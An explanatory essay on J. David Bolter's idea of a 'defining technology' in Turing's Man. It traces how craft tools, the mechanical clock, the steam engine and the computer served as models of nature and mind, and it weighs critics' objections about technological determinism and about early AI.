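# J. David Bolter's idea of a "defining technology" in Turing's Man

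## What did Bolter mean by a "defining technology"?

J. David Bolter used "defining technology" to mean a technology that a culture uses as a metaphor, model or symbol in its science, philosophy and literature, and so to picture nature and human beings. He introduced the term in *Turing's Man: Western Culture in the Computer Age* (1984), where he placed the computer in a series with the hand tools of ancient Greece, the mechanical clock and the steam engine. He argued that people who work with computers are coming to think of themselves as processors of information.

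Bolter was a classicist at the University of North Carolina who also had a master's degree in computer science and had been a visiting fellow in the subject at Yale. His book draws on both fields. The argument about defining technologies takes up the first two chapters, about forty of the book's 264 pages. The philosopher A. J. Ayer, reviewing it for The New York Review of Books in March 1984, noted that most of the book deals with technical detail, but he thought its originality lay in how Bolter sets technical developments in their culture.

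The book's title refers to Alan Turing (1912–1954), the English mathematician who described an abstract computing device in 1936 and proposed a test for machine intelligence in 1950. Bolter writes that the computer redefines the human being as an "information processor" and nature as "information to be processed", and he calls "those who accept this view of man and nature" Turing's men. The physicist John Ziman quotes this passage in a 1985 London Review of Books article also titled *Turing's Man*.

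Turing's man holds a belief that can spread whether or not anyone builds a thinking machine. In *Turing's Man*, a student's annotation of the first two chapters of Bolter's book for a University of Chicago course on media theory, Knox (2004) reports that Bolter thought it unimportant whether Turing's forecast of human-like computers by the year 2000 came true. He was interested in how believing it affected people. He also thought that people could come to hold this belief without choosing it. Ayer quotes him as writing that "We are all liable to become Turing's men" if we work closely with the computer for long enough and begin to talk and think in its terms. Ayer complained that Bolter sometimes writes as if this had already happened to everyone, when many people plainly do not see themselves that way.

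### The parts of the definition

For Bolter, a defining technology "develops links, metaphorical or otherwise, with a culture's science, philosophy, or literature". Thinkers and writers find it "always available to serve as a metaphor, example, model, or symbol". *Western Culture in the Computer Age*, Lehmann-Haupt's (1984) review for the New York Times news service, quotes this definition.

"Always available" implies that the technology is familiar. An image drawn from a machine that nobody has seen explains nothing. Plato could use a spindle in the account of the afterlife that ends the *Republic* because his readers knew what a spindle did.

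For a familiar technology to be a defining one, thinkers must also borrow ideas from it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the summer 1984 issue of the journal *Daedalus*, Bolter writes that Plato and Aristotle, for example, took metaphors from the Greek craftsman, and Descartes and Leibniz took them from the clockmakers. He adds that in the computer age, technologists have stopped waiting for philosophers to do this and have begun to make their own pronouncements about knowledge, meaning and the mind.

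The phrase "metaphorical or otherwise" makes the definition broader than it may seem, because some of the links Bolter has in mind are practical. According to Knox, the mechanical clock divided time into arbitrary mathematical units, and thinkers who grew used to these units came to treat time as an abstract quantity, which affected astronomy and physics. This could happen without anyone comparing the universe to a clock. A historian would look for evidence of such practical influence in changes in measurement and calculation, and for evidence of metaphorical influence in changes in what philosophers wrote.

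The borrowing must also change how people see things. Knox describes a change in both people's conception of themselves and their relation to nature. The comparison has to enter the way a culture explains the world, so one poem comparing a lover's heart to a clock does not make the clock a defining technology.

Widespread use is therefore not enough to make a technology defining. Knox gives electric lighting and mass communications as Bolter's contrasting examples. Both changed modern life, and Knox grants them some effect on how people see themselves. But in his account, only the computer now gives psychologists, neuroscientists and the general public their main image of the mind. In *Daedalus*, Bolter similarly writes that modern society depends on fertilizer and fossil fuels for food, railroads and airplanes for transport, and titanium for defence, but that "a whole way of looking at the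 human mind now depends" on the computer.

This test sorts the clear cases well but is less help with borderline ones, because Bolter also says in the essay that each technology has had "its own peculiar power as a metaphor". If all technologies have some of this power, a defining technology is one that has a great deal of it, and the definition sets no threshold.

Bolter applies the term to four main cases. The table follows Knox's summary, except that the views of human beings associated with Greek handicraft and the clock come from Ziman.

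| Period | Defining technology | Picture of nature | Picture of the human being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Greece | Manual: the drop spindle and the potter's wheel | A living cosmos that works on the principles of handicraft | An outward form, like the statue in the fable of the sculptor Pygmalion |
| Western Europe after the Middle Ages | Mechanical: the weight-driven clock | A moving machine that runs in measurable time | A clockwork automaton |
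| The industrial revolution | Dynamic: the steam engine | A source of power for people to dominate | A heat engine that burns fuel |
| From the late 1940s | Electronic: the digital computer | Data to capture and compute | An information processor |

Bolter treats the clock and the steam engine as two stages of a single Western European era, so his four technologies yield only three broad types of person. The last column also shifts from the body to the mind. The clock and the steam engine served mainly as pictures of the body, although the eighteenth-century philosopher La Mettrie caused a scandal by extending clockwork to the mind. The computer served mainly as a picture of the mind from the start, which helps explain why Bolter considered it the most radical of the four.

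### Does the technology cause the worldview?

Bolter uses the word "links" in his definition, which leaves open which way the influence runs. On a strong reading, the technology causes the worldview, so a society that fills up with clocks will come to believe in a clockwork universe. This is a version of technological determinism, the view that technology is the main cause of social and cultural change. On a weak reading, the technology supplies images for ideas that have other causes, in religion, mathematics or economic life.

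Knox suspects Bolter of holding the strong view. He writes that the arguments "seem to be in the McLuhanesque vein of technological determinism", a reference to Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian theorist who explained social change by changes in communication media. Knox presents this as a first impression, and he goes on to praise the book for tracing particular connections between how the computer works and the culture around it. Some of the determinism may also come from Knox's own phrasing, since he writes that the clock "caused" thinkers to quantify time and does not put the verb in quotation marks.

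Still, Bolter's own words give the charge some support. His warning that "we are all liable to become Turing's men" describes a causal process in which long, close work with a machine changes how a person thinks. It also implies that heavy users of computers should hold the information-processing view more often than light users do. In *Daedalus*, he adds that without the computer, or the excitement around it, artificial intelligence "no longer convinces or threatens us". This implies that the technology is necessary for the conviction, but not that it is sufficient.

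Elsewhere in the same essay, Bolter is much more careful. He writes that man's view of his own nature has always been "conditioned in part by his contemporary technology". He says the computer and artificial intelligence are "not solely responsible" for the new picture of the mind, since structuralism in linguistics and anthropology, behavioural psychology and symbolic logic all contributed, and the computer gave these lines of thought a "technological focus". Near the end, he says that views of the mind change from age to age under the influence of social conventions, poets and philosophers as well as technical metaphors. He adds that "thinking through technology" is as old as technology but has never yet become the dominant way of thinking in Western culture, a remark that is hard to reconcile with technological determinism. The essay appeared within months of the book, so it does not look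 like a retreat under criticism.

Symbolic logic is a practical example of a technological focus. *Het tijdperk van de computer*, a review article in the 1986–87 volume of the Flemish journal Streven, follows Bolter's account of the subject through long quotations from the Dutch translation of his book. In 1910, decades before the first electronic computer, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead published *Principia Mathematica*, their attempt to base mathematics on logic. Few philosophers could follow the work, and symbolic logic remained a specialist subject until engineers found that they could build its two-valued truth functions (rules that take "true" and "false" as inputs and return one or the other) into electronic circuits. Programmers then began to use these functions daily. Bolter thought that this daily success persuades Turing's man that formal logic is the only way to think,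 or at least the preferred one.

In this example, the idea came first, and the computer helped it spread and gave it prestige. The computer had more influence than the weak reading allows, because without it a different set of ideas about the mind might have prevailed. But that influence falls well short of determinism, because the computer did not produce the logic. This middle position fits Bolter's words best. A defining technology favours some of the ideas already in circulation and makes them look obvious.

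Bolter comes closer to determinism on whether a society can stop a technology. A second *Streven* article, *Hoe gevaarlijk is de mens van Turing?* ("How dangerous is Turing's man?"), reports his view that attempts to hold back technical progress almost always fail. An engineer who refuses to build microprocessors for cruise missiles may deserve admiration, he argues, but others will take the job. The reviewer objects that Bolter here counts an action as meaningful only if it has an immediate, useful effect. Bolter does expect people to resist the worldview that comes with the machine, which is consistent with believing they can't stop the machine itself. He predicts that the computer age's neglect of deep human motives will provoke a strong cultural reaction, as the industrial revolution provoked Romanticism.

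Few scholars today accept the strong reading. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) describes the dominant academic approach as social shaping, in which social groups and their choices form a technology as it develops. It contrasts this approach with the public debate about AI, which remains determinist. The change in academic opinion does not refute Bolter, but it means that anyone defending the strong reading has to show what the technology did that its makers and users had not already set in motion.

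### The first clockmaker

A Dutch reviewer pressed that point in 1987. The last part of his review, headed *Alles veilig* ("All safe"), contains an argument about the inventor of the clock. The contents list in Vrij Nederland's *Boekenbijlage 1987* (1987), the book supplement of a Dutch weekly, names the reviewer as Jona Oberski, a novelist and nuclear physicist, and misprints Bolter's name as "Boller". The review, "Kunstmatige intelligentie zal nooit bestaan" ("Artificial intelligence will never exist"), ran on page 12 of issue 4. The front page of that issue, which opens with van der Heijden's *Van een ‘blauwe beul’ tot een degelijk, maar niet flauw blaadje* (1987), is dated 24 January 1987.

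Oberski assumes, for the sake of argument, that people are what they think, consciously and unconsciously, and that what they do is part of that. It follows that only a person who already thought like a clock could have made the first clock, even if that person had no word for it. The clockmaker then naturally sees the clock as a metaphor for himself and for others. Oberski adds that clocks sell well because so many people are already clocks. He allows that the comparison may be fruitful, but he sees a danger when clockmakers try to prove that every human being is nothing but a clock and feel entitled to replace those who are not.

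This is a serious objection to the strong reading, because if clocklike thinking produced the clock, the clock cannot be the original source of that thinking. A defender of the strong reading can reply that one clock-minded inventor does not explain a clock-minded civilization, and that millions of people who never built a clock may have learned the habit from the machine. Oberski means his remark about sales to rule out this reply, but he gives no evidence for it, and a town might buy a clock simply to know when to ring the bells. He also assumes that people must think like a machine to invent it, which they need not do.

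The history of the computer supports Bolter better than that of the clock, because the comparison between reasoning and mechanism was written down before the hardware existed. Turing described his abstract machine in 1936 while asking how far logical reasoning resembles a mechanical procedure, and Ayer dates the first programmable electronic computer to 1949.

The weak reading is consistent with all this because it doesn't require the technology to come before the idea. Bolter himself concedes in *Daedalus* that "any invention reflects to some extent the intellect and character of its inventor". But the weak reading risks becoming trivial, since it is hard to see why anyone should call the clock "defining" if it only reflected what people already thought. Bolter's answer, in the same passage, is that the computer is an imperfect mirror, which magnifies the human capacities most like information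 processing and diminishes the rest. An inventor puts one way of thinking into a machine, and the people who use the machine then come to overrate that way of thinking. On this account, Bolter can be right about the clock's later effects even though Oberski is right about its origins.

Oberski also questions Bolter's advice. He reads Bolter as wanting people who are not Turing's men to use computers for their own purposes, such as building databases for historical research, and so draw Turing's men toward other ways of thinking. Oberski doubts that this can work, because by Bolter's own analysis hard technology dominates soft thinking. If the strong reading is correct, he has found a contradiction, since the historians would become Turing's men long before they changed how any of Turing's men think. The advice makes sense only if people can use a machine heavily and still have some control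 over how it affects their view of themselves.

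## How did Bolter connect craft tools, the clock and the steam engine with the thought of their time?

Bolter discussed craft tools, the clock and the steam engine before he turned to the computer. The evidence for a link with the thought of the time is strongest for the clock, because seventeenth-century philosophers openly compared the world to one. Craft shaped how Plato and Aristotle explained things, though the spindle and the potter's wheel mattered less than Bolter suggests. The steam engine changed the study of the body, but the wish for power over nature is older than the engine.

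### Craft tools and the Greek cosmos

A drop spindle is a short, weighted stick with a hook at one end. The spinner hooks loose wool onto it, sets it twirling and lets it hang. The weight keeps the stick turning, which twists the wool into thread as the spinner feeds in more. A potter's wheel is a heavy disc that turns on a pivot while the potter presses wet clay into a round vessel. Both the spinner and the potter guide the result by touch. Lehmann-Haupt takes the spindle to stand for technology as "a controlled application of power".

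*Pre-machine Clues to Post-machine Experience* (2008), a blog post, quotes a passage from the book on this "technology of the hand". Bolter writes that an Athenian pottery shop might employ seventy men working to set designs, yet each pot still bore some mark of the potter's hand. He suggests that something in the ancients' outlook, "perhaps the reliance on slavery", kept them content with their traditional sources of power. On this account, the outlook shaped the technology, which is the reverse of what a determinist would expect.

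According to Knox, Bolter concluded that the ancients applied "the principles of manual technology" to the universe as a whole. His best-known example comes from the end of Plato's *Republic*, where a soldier named Er returns from the dead. Er has seen a column of light running through heaven and earth, and the spindle of Necessity hanging from the chains of heaven. The spindle has eight whorls, nested one inside another, for the fixed stars, the Sun, the Moon and the five planets the Greeks knew. The whole spindle turns one way on the knees of the goddess Necessity, while the seven inner whorls turn slowly the other way at different speeds.

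No spinner could have used the spindle Plato describes. A real whorl is a single weight that turns in one piece, but Plato asks his readers to imagine one scooped out and filled with others. He seems to have started from what astronomers knew about the planets and altered the spindle to fit. The spindle gave him a picture of the heavens and a link with the Fates, whom Greek poets had long described as spinners, but not the astronomy. In the same passage he compares the light that binds the heavens to the under-girders of a warship.

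Plato's *Timaeus* supports Bolter better, because it explains the universe through craft. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Timaeus* (2005), a divine Craftsman in the dialogue copies an eternal model and imposes mathematical order on chaos. A craftsman has a plan, a material and a purpose, and Plato uses all three to explain why the universe is orderly and good. Thomas Kjeller Johansen, a scholar of ancient philosophy, points out that Plato thought craftsmen in general aim at the best possible product. But the Craftsman's product is a living being with a body and a soul, and human craftsmen don't make living things. The idea of a living cosmos, which Bolter associates with handicraft, must therefore come partly from a source other than craft.

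Aristotle had no divine craftsman, but he still used craft to explain nature. In the *Physics* he illustrates matter and form with a statue, whose matter is the bronze and whose form is the shape the sculptor gives it. He applies the same distinction to plants and animals, though their form develops from within. In *Generation of Animals* he compares the father's part in conception to the work of a carpenter, who shapes wood through the movement of his tools without any part of himself passing into it. Ayer found Bolter "very convincing" on the imprint that weaving and pottery left on both philosophers. But Aristotle draws his examples just as readily from sculpture, house-building and medicine, so they support a link with skilled work in general.

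Both philosophers had a low opinion of the people who did this work. Plato put craftsmen in the lowest class of his ideal city, and Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that the best city would not make them citizens. This counts against a popular version of Bolter's idea, in which people model the mind on the most advanced invention of their day. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) gives that version, citing the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, with a hydraulic clock as the Greeks' model. Bolter's definition requires only that a technology be familiar, and pottery could be familiar even to a philosopher who looked down on potters, since he could see pots made every day.

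His generalization to "the ancients" is weaker. The Greek atomists explained the world by particles moving in empty space, without a craftsman. Ilievski (2022) reports that even a Platonist, Antiochus of Ascalon in the first century BC, had no separate craftsman god in his physics because he merged him with the soul of the world.

Greek technology also went beyond handicraft. The Antikythera mechanism, which divers recovered from a shipwreck in 1901, is a bronze device from the second or first century BC with at least thirty gears. Turning a handle moved pointers that showed the positions of the Sun and Moon and the dates of possible eclipses. Its gear ratios are based on astronomical cycles, such as the nineteen years after which the Moon's phases return to the same dates. The mechanism contradicts Bolter's statement, in the passage on Athenian potters, that all ancient technical discoveries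 lacked a theoretical basis.

The mechanism is weaker evidence against Bolter's reading of Plato and Aristotle, who died about a century or more before it was built. Later writers who knew of such models could still think in terms of craft. In Cicero's *On the Nature of the Gods*, a Stoic speaker describes a device that reproduced the motions of the Sun, Moon and planets. He is interested in its maker rather than its gears, and argues that if the model needed an intelligent maker, so did the sky.

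### The mechanical clock

In a weight-driven clock, a weight hangs from a cord wound around a drum. As the weight sinks, it turns the drum and a train of gears. The escapement keeps it from falling faster and faster. In the medieval design, the last wheel has saw-like teeth, and a rod with two small plates runs across it. A tooth pushes one plate aside, which turns the rod and swings a weighted bar. The swing brings the other plate into the path of a tooth on the opposite side. The wheel stops briefly, pushes the bar back and moves on. Each swing lets the wheel advance by the same small step, so the weight falls in a series of nearly equal beats, which the gears count.

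A clock shows how one simple cause can keep many parts moving in order, unattended. Bolter calls its effect on the mechanistic philosophies of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries "the best historical example" of technology shaping people's view of themselves. Historians of science broadly agree that the comparison mattered. Frans van Lunteren, in *Clocks to Computers* (2016), describes how mechanical pictures of nature replaced organic ones in the seventeenth century. People had compared the world to a machine before, but now they held that it worked the same way. If particles pass on motion by contact, as the wheels of a clock do, then neither the universe nor the body needs a soul to move it. The chemist Robert Boyle often referred to the great clock of Strasbourg. Thomas Hobbes extended the image to politics, describing the state as an artificial man with a spring for a heart.

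René Descartes treated the living body as a machine, but not the mind. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) he argued that a machine might pass for a monkey but never for a human being, because it could not respond sensibly to everything people said to it. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz compared the soul and the body to two clocks that agree, without any connection between them, because their maker built them perfectly. He also denied that mechanism could explain perception. If we could enlarge a thinking machine to the size of a mill and walk around inside, he wrote, we would find only parts pushing one another.

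Julien Offray de La Mettrie dropped these reservations in *L'Homme machine* (1747), where he called the body a machine that winds its own springs. He was a physician, and much of his evidence was medical, such as the effects of fever, food and opium on how people think. He used clockwork as an image for a conclusion he had other reasons to draw. Descartes, Leibniz and La Mettrie all borrowed from clockwork but disagreed about the mind, so the clock cannot have determined their views of the mind.

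Bolter adds the automata of the eighteenth century, which he says illustrated mechanically what Descartes and Leibniz had argued philosophically. Jacques de Vaucanson built a duck that quacked, ate and excreted, and the Jaquet-Droz family built a boy who wrote a message and a girl who played a keyboard. "Illustrated" is accurate, because Vaucanson first showed the duck in 1739, after both Descartes (d. 1650) and Leibniz (d. 1716) had died. La Mettrie, however, knew Vaucanson's work and cited it. The duck was poor evidence for a mechanical theory of life, because its digestion was faked. It stored the grain it swallowed and released droppings Vaucanson had prepared in advance. Descartes had older machines in mind, some of which ran on water. In his *Treatise on Man* he compared the nerves to the pipes of the fountains that moved statues in royal gardens.

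Bolter dates mechanical clocks to the thirteenth century and their philosophical effect to the seventeenth. Owen Barfield, in a passage quoted in NetFuture's *The Future Does Not Compute*, recalled his astonishment at how widely the clock served as a metaphor soon after its invention. But if clocks were enough to produce the mechanical philosophy, it is hard to see why their full effect took some four hundred years. The mathematics of motion changed in the meantime. Van Lunteren stresses the new idea that a moving body keeps moving without a continuing cause, which made a self-running universe much easier to believe in.

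### Did clocks lead to Copernicus and Kepler?

Knox reports the bolder claim that the abstract idea of time encouraged by clocks led to Copernicus's Sun-centred theory and Kepler's laws of planetary motion. His one-sentence summary may simplify a more careful argument, but the claim as he states it is mostly wrong.

Astronomers could divide time into equal units without mechanical clocks, as Ptolemy did when he calculated in equal hours in the second century. Copernicus wrote in the preface to his 1543 book that astronomers could not agree on the length of the year or on a consistent system of the heavens, so he searched ancient authors and found in Cicero and Plutarch that some Greeks had believed the Earth moved. Clocks play no part in this account of his motives, but he does use an old phrase, the "machine of the world", and says that the best of all craftsmen made it. That sentence combines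 Bolter's Greek image of the craftsman with his mechanical image of the world.

Johannes Kepler is a better example, though only of the metaphor. In 1596 he suggested that a soul in the Sun moved the planets. In a letter of February 1605 he wrote that the machine of the universe is "similar to a clock". According to van Lunteren, he changed his mind because the force moving the planets grew weaker with distance, which suggested a bodily cause. Kepler used the clock to express this conclusion, and it may have helped him develop it.

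The clocks of the time were of little help as instruments, since they could drift by a quarter of an hour a day. Kepler derived his laws from the naked-eye observations of Tycho Brahe, who owned several clocks and did not trust them. Christiaan Huygens invented the much more accurate pendulum clock in 1656, twenty-six years after Kepler's death. Precise clocks then became vital to astronomy, but too late for the discoveries in Knox's summary.

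Some of the influence ran from ideas to machines. The historian Derek de Solla Price argued in 1959 that the mechanical clock developed from models of the heavens and that telling the time was at first almost a by-product. The Antikythera mechanism shows that geared models of the heavens are older than mechanical clocks, and some of the most elaborate early clocks were also planetary displays, such as the one Giovanni de' Dondi completed in Padua in 1364. David Landes, in *Revolution in Time* (1983), put more weight on monasteries, which had to ring bells for prayer at set hours. Both may be right about different clocks. But if Price is even partly right, philosophers who compared the heavens to a clock were comparing them to a machine developed from models of the heavens. That supports Oberski's suspicion that the idea came before the clock better than anything Oberski offered.

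### The steam engine

A steam engine burns fuel to boil water and uses the steam to move a piston. In the earliest piston engines, steam filled a cylinder and then condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and the outside air rather than the steam pushed the piston in. This may be why Knox lists vacuum pumps beside steam engines under Bolter's "dynamic technology". A steam engine turns heat into mechanical work, and Knox says that Bolter saw in this a new metaphor for the body, as a heat engine that turns fuel into power.

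Van Lunteren identifies some users of the steam engine metaphor, whom Knox's summary doesn't name. In the mid-nineteenth century, a group of physiologists in Berlin, including Hermann von Helmholtz and Emil du Bois-Reymond, argued that an organism, like a steam engine, turns the chemical energy of its fuel into heat and work. The amounts match exactly, leaving nothing for a separate "vital force" to do. This comparison is more precise than most of the clock comparisons because it makes a claim about measurable quantities. The engine also contributed to the concept of energy itself, since physicists adopted ideas such as "work" that others had developed to analyse machines.

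The comparison of the body to a steam engine drew only partly on the engine. In the 1780s Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace put a guinea pig in a chamber surrounded by ice and measured how much ice its body heat melted. They compared this with the heat of burning charcoal and concluded that breathing is a slow form of combustion. The idea that the body burns fuel was therefore already available, and the steam engine added the idea that the body converts that fuel into work. The comparison is also false if taken literally, because a heat engine gets its work from heat flowing from a hot place to a colder one, while a muscle is at nearly the same temperature throughout.

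According to Knox, Bolter also thought that the new focus on power led to an obsession with dominating nature, and so to the abuse of workers and the environment. The ambition to dominate nature was older than the steam engine, which gave people far greater means to pursue it. Francis Bacon was calling for human power over nature in 1620, and Descartes hoped in 1637 that science would make people the masters and possessors of nature.

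Christopher Lasch argues in *Chip of Fools*, a New Republic review that discusses Bolter's book, that industrialists usually favoured new machines because the machines strengthened their control over workers. He calls it "muddled" to dismiss workers' resistance as an attempt to "postpone the inevitable", as Bolter does. Lasch's claim is too broad, since owners also wanted cheap power to pump mines and drive mills, but he identifies a cause that a history of metaphors leaves out.

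Bolter seems to have ranked the steam engine below the clock. In his *Daedalus* essay, he names philosophers who borrowed from clockmakers but none who borrowed from the steam engine, which appears only as a step in machines' growing independence from their operators. He says this trend may have begun centuries earlier with windmills, waterwheels and the clock itself. Lehmann-Haupt, however, presents both the clock and the steam engine as later equivalents of the spindle, which suggests that the book gives them equal standing.

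### The problem of selection

A historian who picks one technology for each age can always find some thinkers who used it. One check is whether other people choose the same technologies.

| Period | Bolter | van Lunteren | *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Greece | Spindle and potter's wheel | None (his list begins in the seventeenth century) | Hydraulic clock |
| Seventeenth century | Clock | Clock | Clockwork |
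| Late eighteenth century | Clock, then steam engine | Balance | Clockwork, then steam engine |
| Nineteenth century | Steam engine | Steam engine | Steam engine |
| Late twentieth century | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The lists share the clock, the steam engine and the computer, which is some evidence that Bolter did not pick them arbitrarily. They differ on Greece and the late eighteenth century. Van Lunteren chooses the balance, or weighing scales, for the late eighteenth century because Lavoisier's chemistry, Adam Smith's supply and demand and the political ideal of divided powers all rely on equilibrium. He admits that any such scheme has to be selective.

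None of the lists includes the printing press. Yet in the clock's century Galileo described nature as a book written in the language of mathematics, a remark Bolter quotes in *Daedalus*, and John Locke compared the newborn mind to white paper. These images draw on writing, which is much older than printing, and the Greeks used similar ones. Plato compared memory to wax that takes the impression of a seal, and Aristotle compared the intellect to a tablet with nothing written on it. At least for ideas about the mind, writing has a better claim than the spindle to be the defining technology of Greece.

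The telegraph raises a similar difficulty for the nineteenth century. Helmholtz and du Bois-Reymond both treated the body's use of food as an engineer would treat fuel, but they compared the nerves to telegraph wires. They therefore used one technology for the body's energy and another for its signals.

It is also unclear how much a name like "the clock" or "the printing press" covers. Graham (2016), in *The Printing Press as Metaphor*, argues that writers who compare the internet to Gutenberg's press let one small artifact stand for a vast and ill-defined social system. Drawing on the historian Leo Marx, she notes that a railway needed tracks, companies, trained workers and standard time zones as well as an engine. Because of those time zones, railways, too, changed how people measured time. Dating an age by its newest machine also distorts it. Steven Shapin, in *How uses, not innovations,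 drive human technology*, observes that people tend to overlook the older things they still use, such as his own teapot, whose design goes back to the seventeenth century.

How much this weakens Bolter's argument depends on whether he thought each age has only one defining technology. Lehmann-Haupt reports him as saying that every important era has had one. But his definition doesn't rule out several at once, and in *Daedalus* he writes of "the current technical metaphors", in the plural. He could still defend the clock's special place by arguing that people used it to explain how nature works, whereas the metaphor of nature as a book suggested only that people could read nature. The same defence would not exclude the telegraph, which gave physiologists a model of how signals travel through the body.

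## How did Bolter think the computer changes our view of nature and mind?

Bolter thought that people who work with computers learn to treat nature as data and thinking as the manipulation of symbols by rule. Interviews and the history of psychology give this claim some support, at least among people who used computers heavily. His account of how AI works, which he based on the programs of the early 1980s, fits today's AI less well.

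### The Turing machine

The Turing machine behind Bolter's title does no physical work, unlike a clock, which moves its hands, or a steam engine, which drives a pump. In a passage that Ayer quotes in The New York Review of Books, Bolter notes that a Turing machine only shifts a marker along a tape, reading and changing the symbols there. Turing described it on paper in 1936, chiefly to show that there are problems no mechanical procedure can settle.

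The tape is a row of cells, each holding a 0, a 1 or nothing. A marker picks out one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, which are its only memory apart from the tape. At each step, the symbol under the marker and the current state determine what the machine writes, which way the marker moves and which state comes next.

A machine needs only two states, "even" and "odd", to tell whether a row contains an even or odd number of 1s. It starts in "even" at the left end of the row. On each 1, it writes 0, moves one cell to the right and switches states. At the blank cell after the row, it writes 1 if its state is "odd" or 0 if it is "even", then halts. With three 1s on the tape, the machine runs as follows (a dash marks a blank cell).

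| Step | Tape before the step | Marker on | State | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 1 – | first cell | even | writes 0, moves right, switches to "odd" |
| 2 | 0 1 1 – | second cell | odd | writes 0, moves right, switches to "even" |
| 3 | 0 0 1 – | third cell | even | writes 0, moves right, switches to "odd" |
| 4 | 0 0 0 – | fourth cell | odd | writes 1 and halts |

The tape now reads 0 0 0 1, and the final 1 means that the number was odd. The person who set up the machine assigned that meaning, while the machine only replaces one mark with another.

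According to Ayer, Bolter compares a Turing machine to a game because both are self-contained. A player starts from a set position, makes one legal move after another and stops when a rule ends the game. Computing the thrust that will put a spacecraft into orbit works the same way, with more data and more rules. Turing also showed that one "universal" machine can do the work of all the others if someone gives it their rules. The computer can therefore serve as a metaphor for more things than the clock can, because it can imitate any process that someone can break down into steps.

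This machine was modeled on a human being. "Computer" used to mean a person who did calculations, and Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described the digital computer as a machine that can do whatever such a person does by following fixed rules from a book. People who compare the mind to a computer are therefore comparing it to a copy of one kind of human work. This fits Bolter's description of the computer as a mirror that enlarges some human abilities and shrinks others.

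### Taking on the qualities of a computer

Bolter thought the important question was "whether humans can and will take on the qualities of digital computers", not whether a computer could think like a human. Ziman quotes this line in the London Review of Books. The German art exhibition documenta's page about the book also quotes the next sentence, in which Bolter calls this both a promise and a threat.

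In another phrase that Ziman quotes, Bolter calls a computer program "discrete, conventional, finite, isolated". It moves in separate steps, uses symbols with agreed meanings, has limited memory and deals only with the data it receives. The world people live in, by contrast, is continuous, and everything in it is connected.

Bolter's *Daedalus* essay explains how using simulation programs might change a person's view of nature. Planners can simulate how a new refinery would affect the air in the next county, or how one factory, two or none would affect unemployment. They set the conditions, run the program, then change the conditions and run it again. This teaches them to compare outcomes and gives them less reason to ask about causes. In time, Bolter writes, people begin to see the real world as "simply one last run of the simulation".

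Ziman replied that all scientific theories simplify. A theorist has to choose which features to represent and where to draw boundaries, and Newton did so with only calculus and long arithmetic. Ziman conceded that scientists will prefer models that are easy to compute. His reply is a good defence of simulation as science, but a sound method doesn't stop people from forgetting that a simulation leaves things out, which was Bolter's worry.

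Ayer gave little weight to Bolter's repeated point that a computer is finite, because the brain also has a finite number of cells. He saw a more serious obstacle in induction, or reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions, because philosophers had no adequate formal theory of it. He also welcomed the change Bolter described, hoping it would help close the gap that seventeenth-century science had opened between human experience and the rest of nature. He hoped, too, that a stronger sense of kinship with nature would enlarge people's sympathies.

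Ziman suggested that computers might have the opposite of the effect Bolter expected. If machines take over exact and tireless calculation, people have less need to think that way themselves. He compared young people's use of computers to riding a bicycle, which extends the muscles without making riders think of themselves as bicycles.

### A metaphor or a model?

AI researchers in the early 1980s said that their programs were scientific models of thought. Bolter disagreed. A physicist's model is a set of equations that she can explore with pencil and paper. She may compare an electric current to water in a pipe to explain the equations, but she doesn't need the comparison. Physicists can also continue their work if their equations turn out not to suit a computer. But AI researchers accept only explanations that can run as step-by-step procedures on a computer, so their method could never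 show them that thinking is something other than computation.

Bolter adds that AI researchers judge a program by its results. He cites the philosopher John Searle, who imagined an English speaker answering questions in Chinese by following written rules for rearranging the characters. The answers are sensible, but the person understands no Chinese. Bolter thought Searle was right by the standards of analytic philosophy, but that programmers might win anyway by ignoring the argument until a new definition of knowledge had replaced the old one.

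Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, objected to the word "metaphor". In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein report a letter in which he told them that programs simulating human thought are theories in the same sense as the differential equations of physics. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell also asked people to think aloud while solving problems and tried to match their programs to what people did. Bolter's charge that AI imitates results without regard to their causes is therefore unfair to them.

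Simon's own account of EPAM, a program that simulated how people memorize things, nevertheless supports Bolter. EPAM worked through its material one item at a time. Since computers work serially, Simon wrote, "it was natural to hypothesize the same seriality in human beings". He was attributing a feature of the machine to the mind. But the hypothesis was testable, which shows that a metaphor can suggest a scientific model. Bolter was therefore wrong to treat the two as alternatives.

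### The shopping graph

Bolter shows what AI does to the mind by imagining a programmer who wants to give a computer some knowledge of shopping. The programmer writes "shopping" in a circle at the top of a sheet of paper and draws lines down to circles for food, clothing and cars. The steps of a grocery trip go under food: drive to the store, take a basket, fill it with vegetables. Driving breaks down into starting the car, leaving the driveway and turning onto the main street. Some lines converge, because people also drive to the clothing store. The programmer adds one person's memories of shopping as more circles, joined to the rest at the right places.

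A circle contains only a label. "Vegetable" gets its meaning in this system from its links to "basket", "grocery store" and other labels. A program answers questions about what people can buy in a grocery store by starting at one label and following the lines to others.

Bolter objects that "anything hidden or unverbalized simply slips through the interstices of that graph". The programmer can include an emotion, but only as another labelled circle with explicit links. Suppose a woman always drives past the nearest store to a more distant one. The programmer can add a circle for her dislike of the nearest store's owner if she knows that is the reason, but has nothing to write in the circle if she doesn't know why she does it.

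Bolter's claim that every AI program represents the mind as such a graph was too sweeping even in 1984. *The Second Self* (Turkle, 1984) describes a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote in the late 1950s. The program chose each move by a vote among several rules of thumb, and it gave more votes to the rules with a better record. Samuel wrote the rules, but the program learned how much each one should count, and it became good enough to beat him.

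Neural networks take this much further. In the 1940s, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nets of simplified nerve cells. Bolter knew of this early work but wrote that such machines "were never more than toys". A modern network consists of many simple units. Each multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Training gradually changes the weights to reduce the network's errors on many examples. A language model learns in this way to predict the next piece of a text. No programmer draws a circle for "shopping", and what the model learns about shops is spread over many weights.

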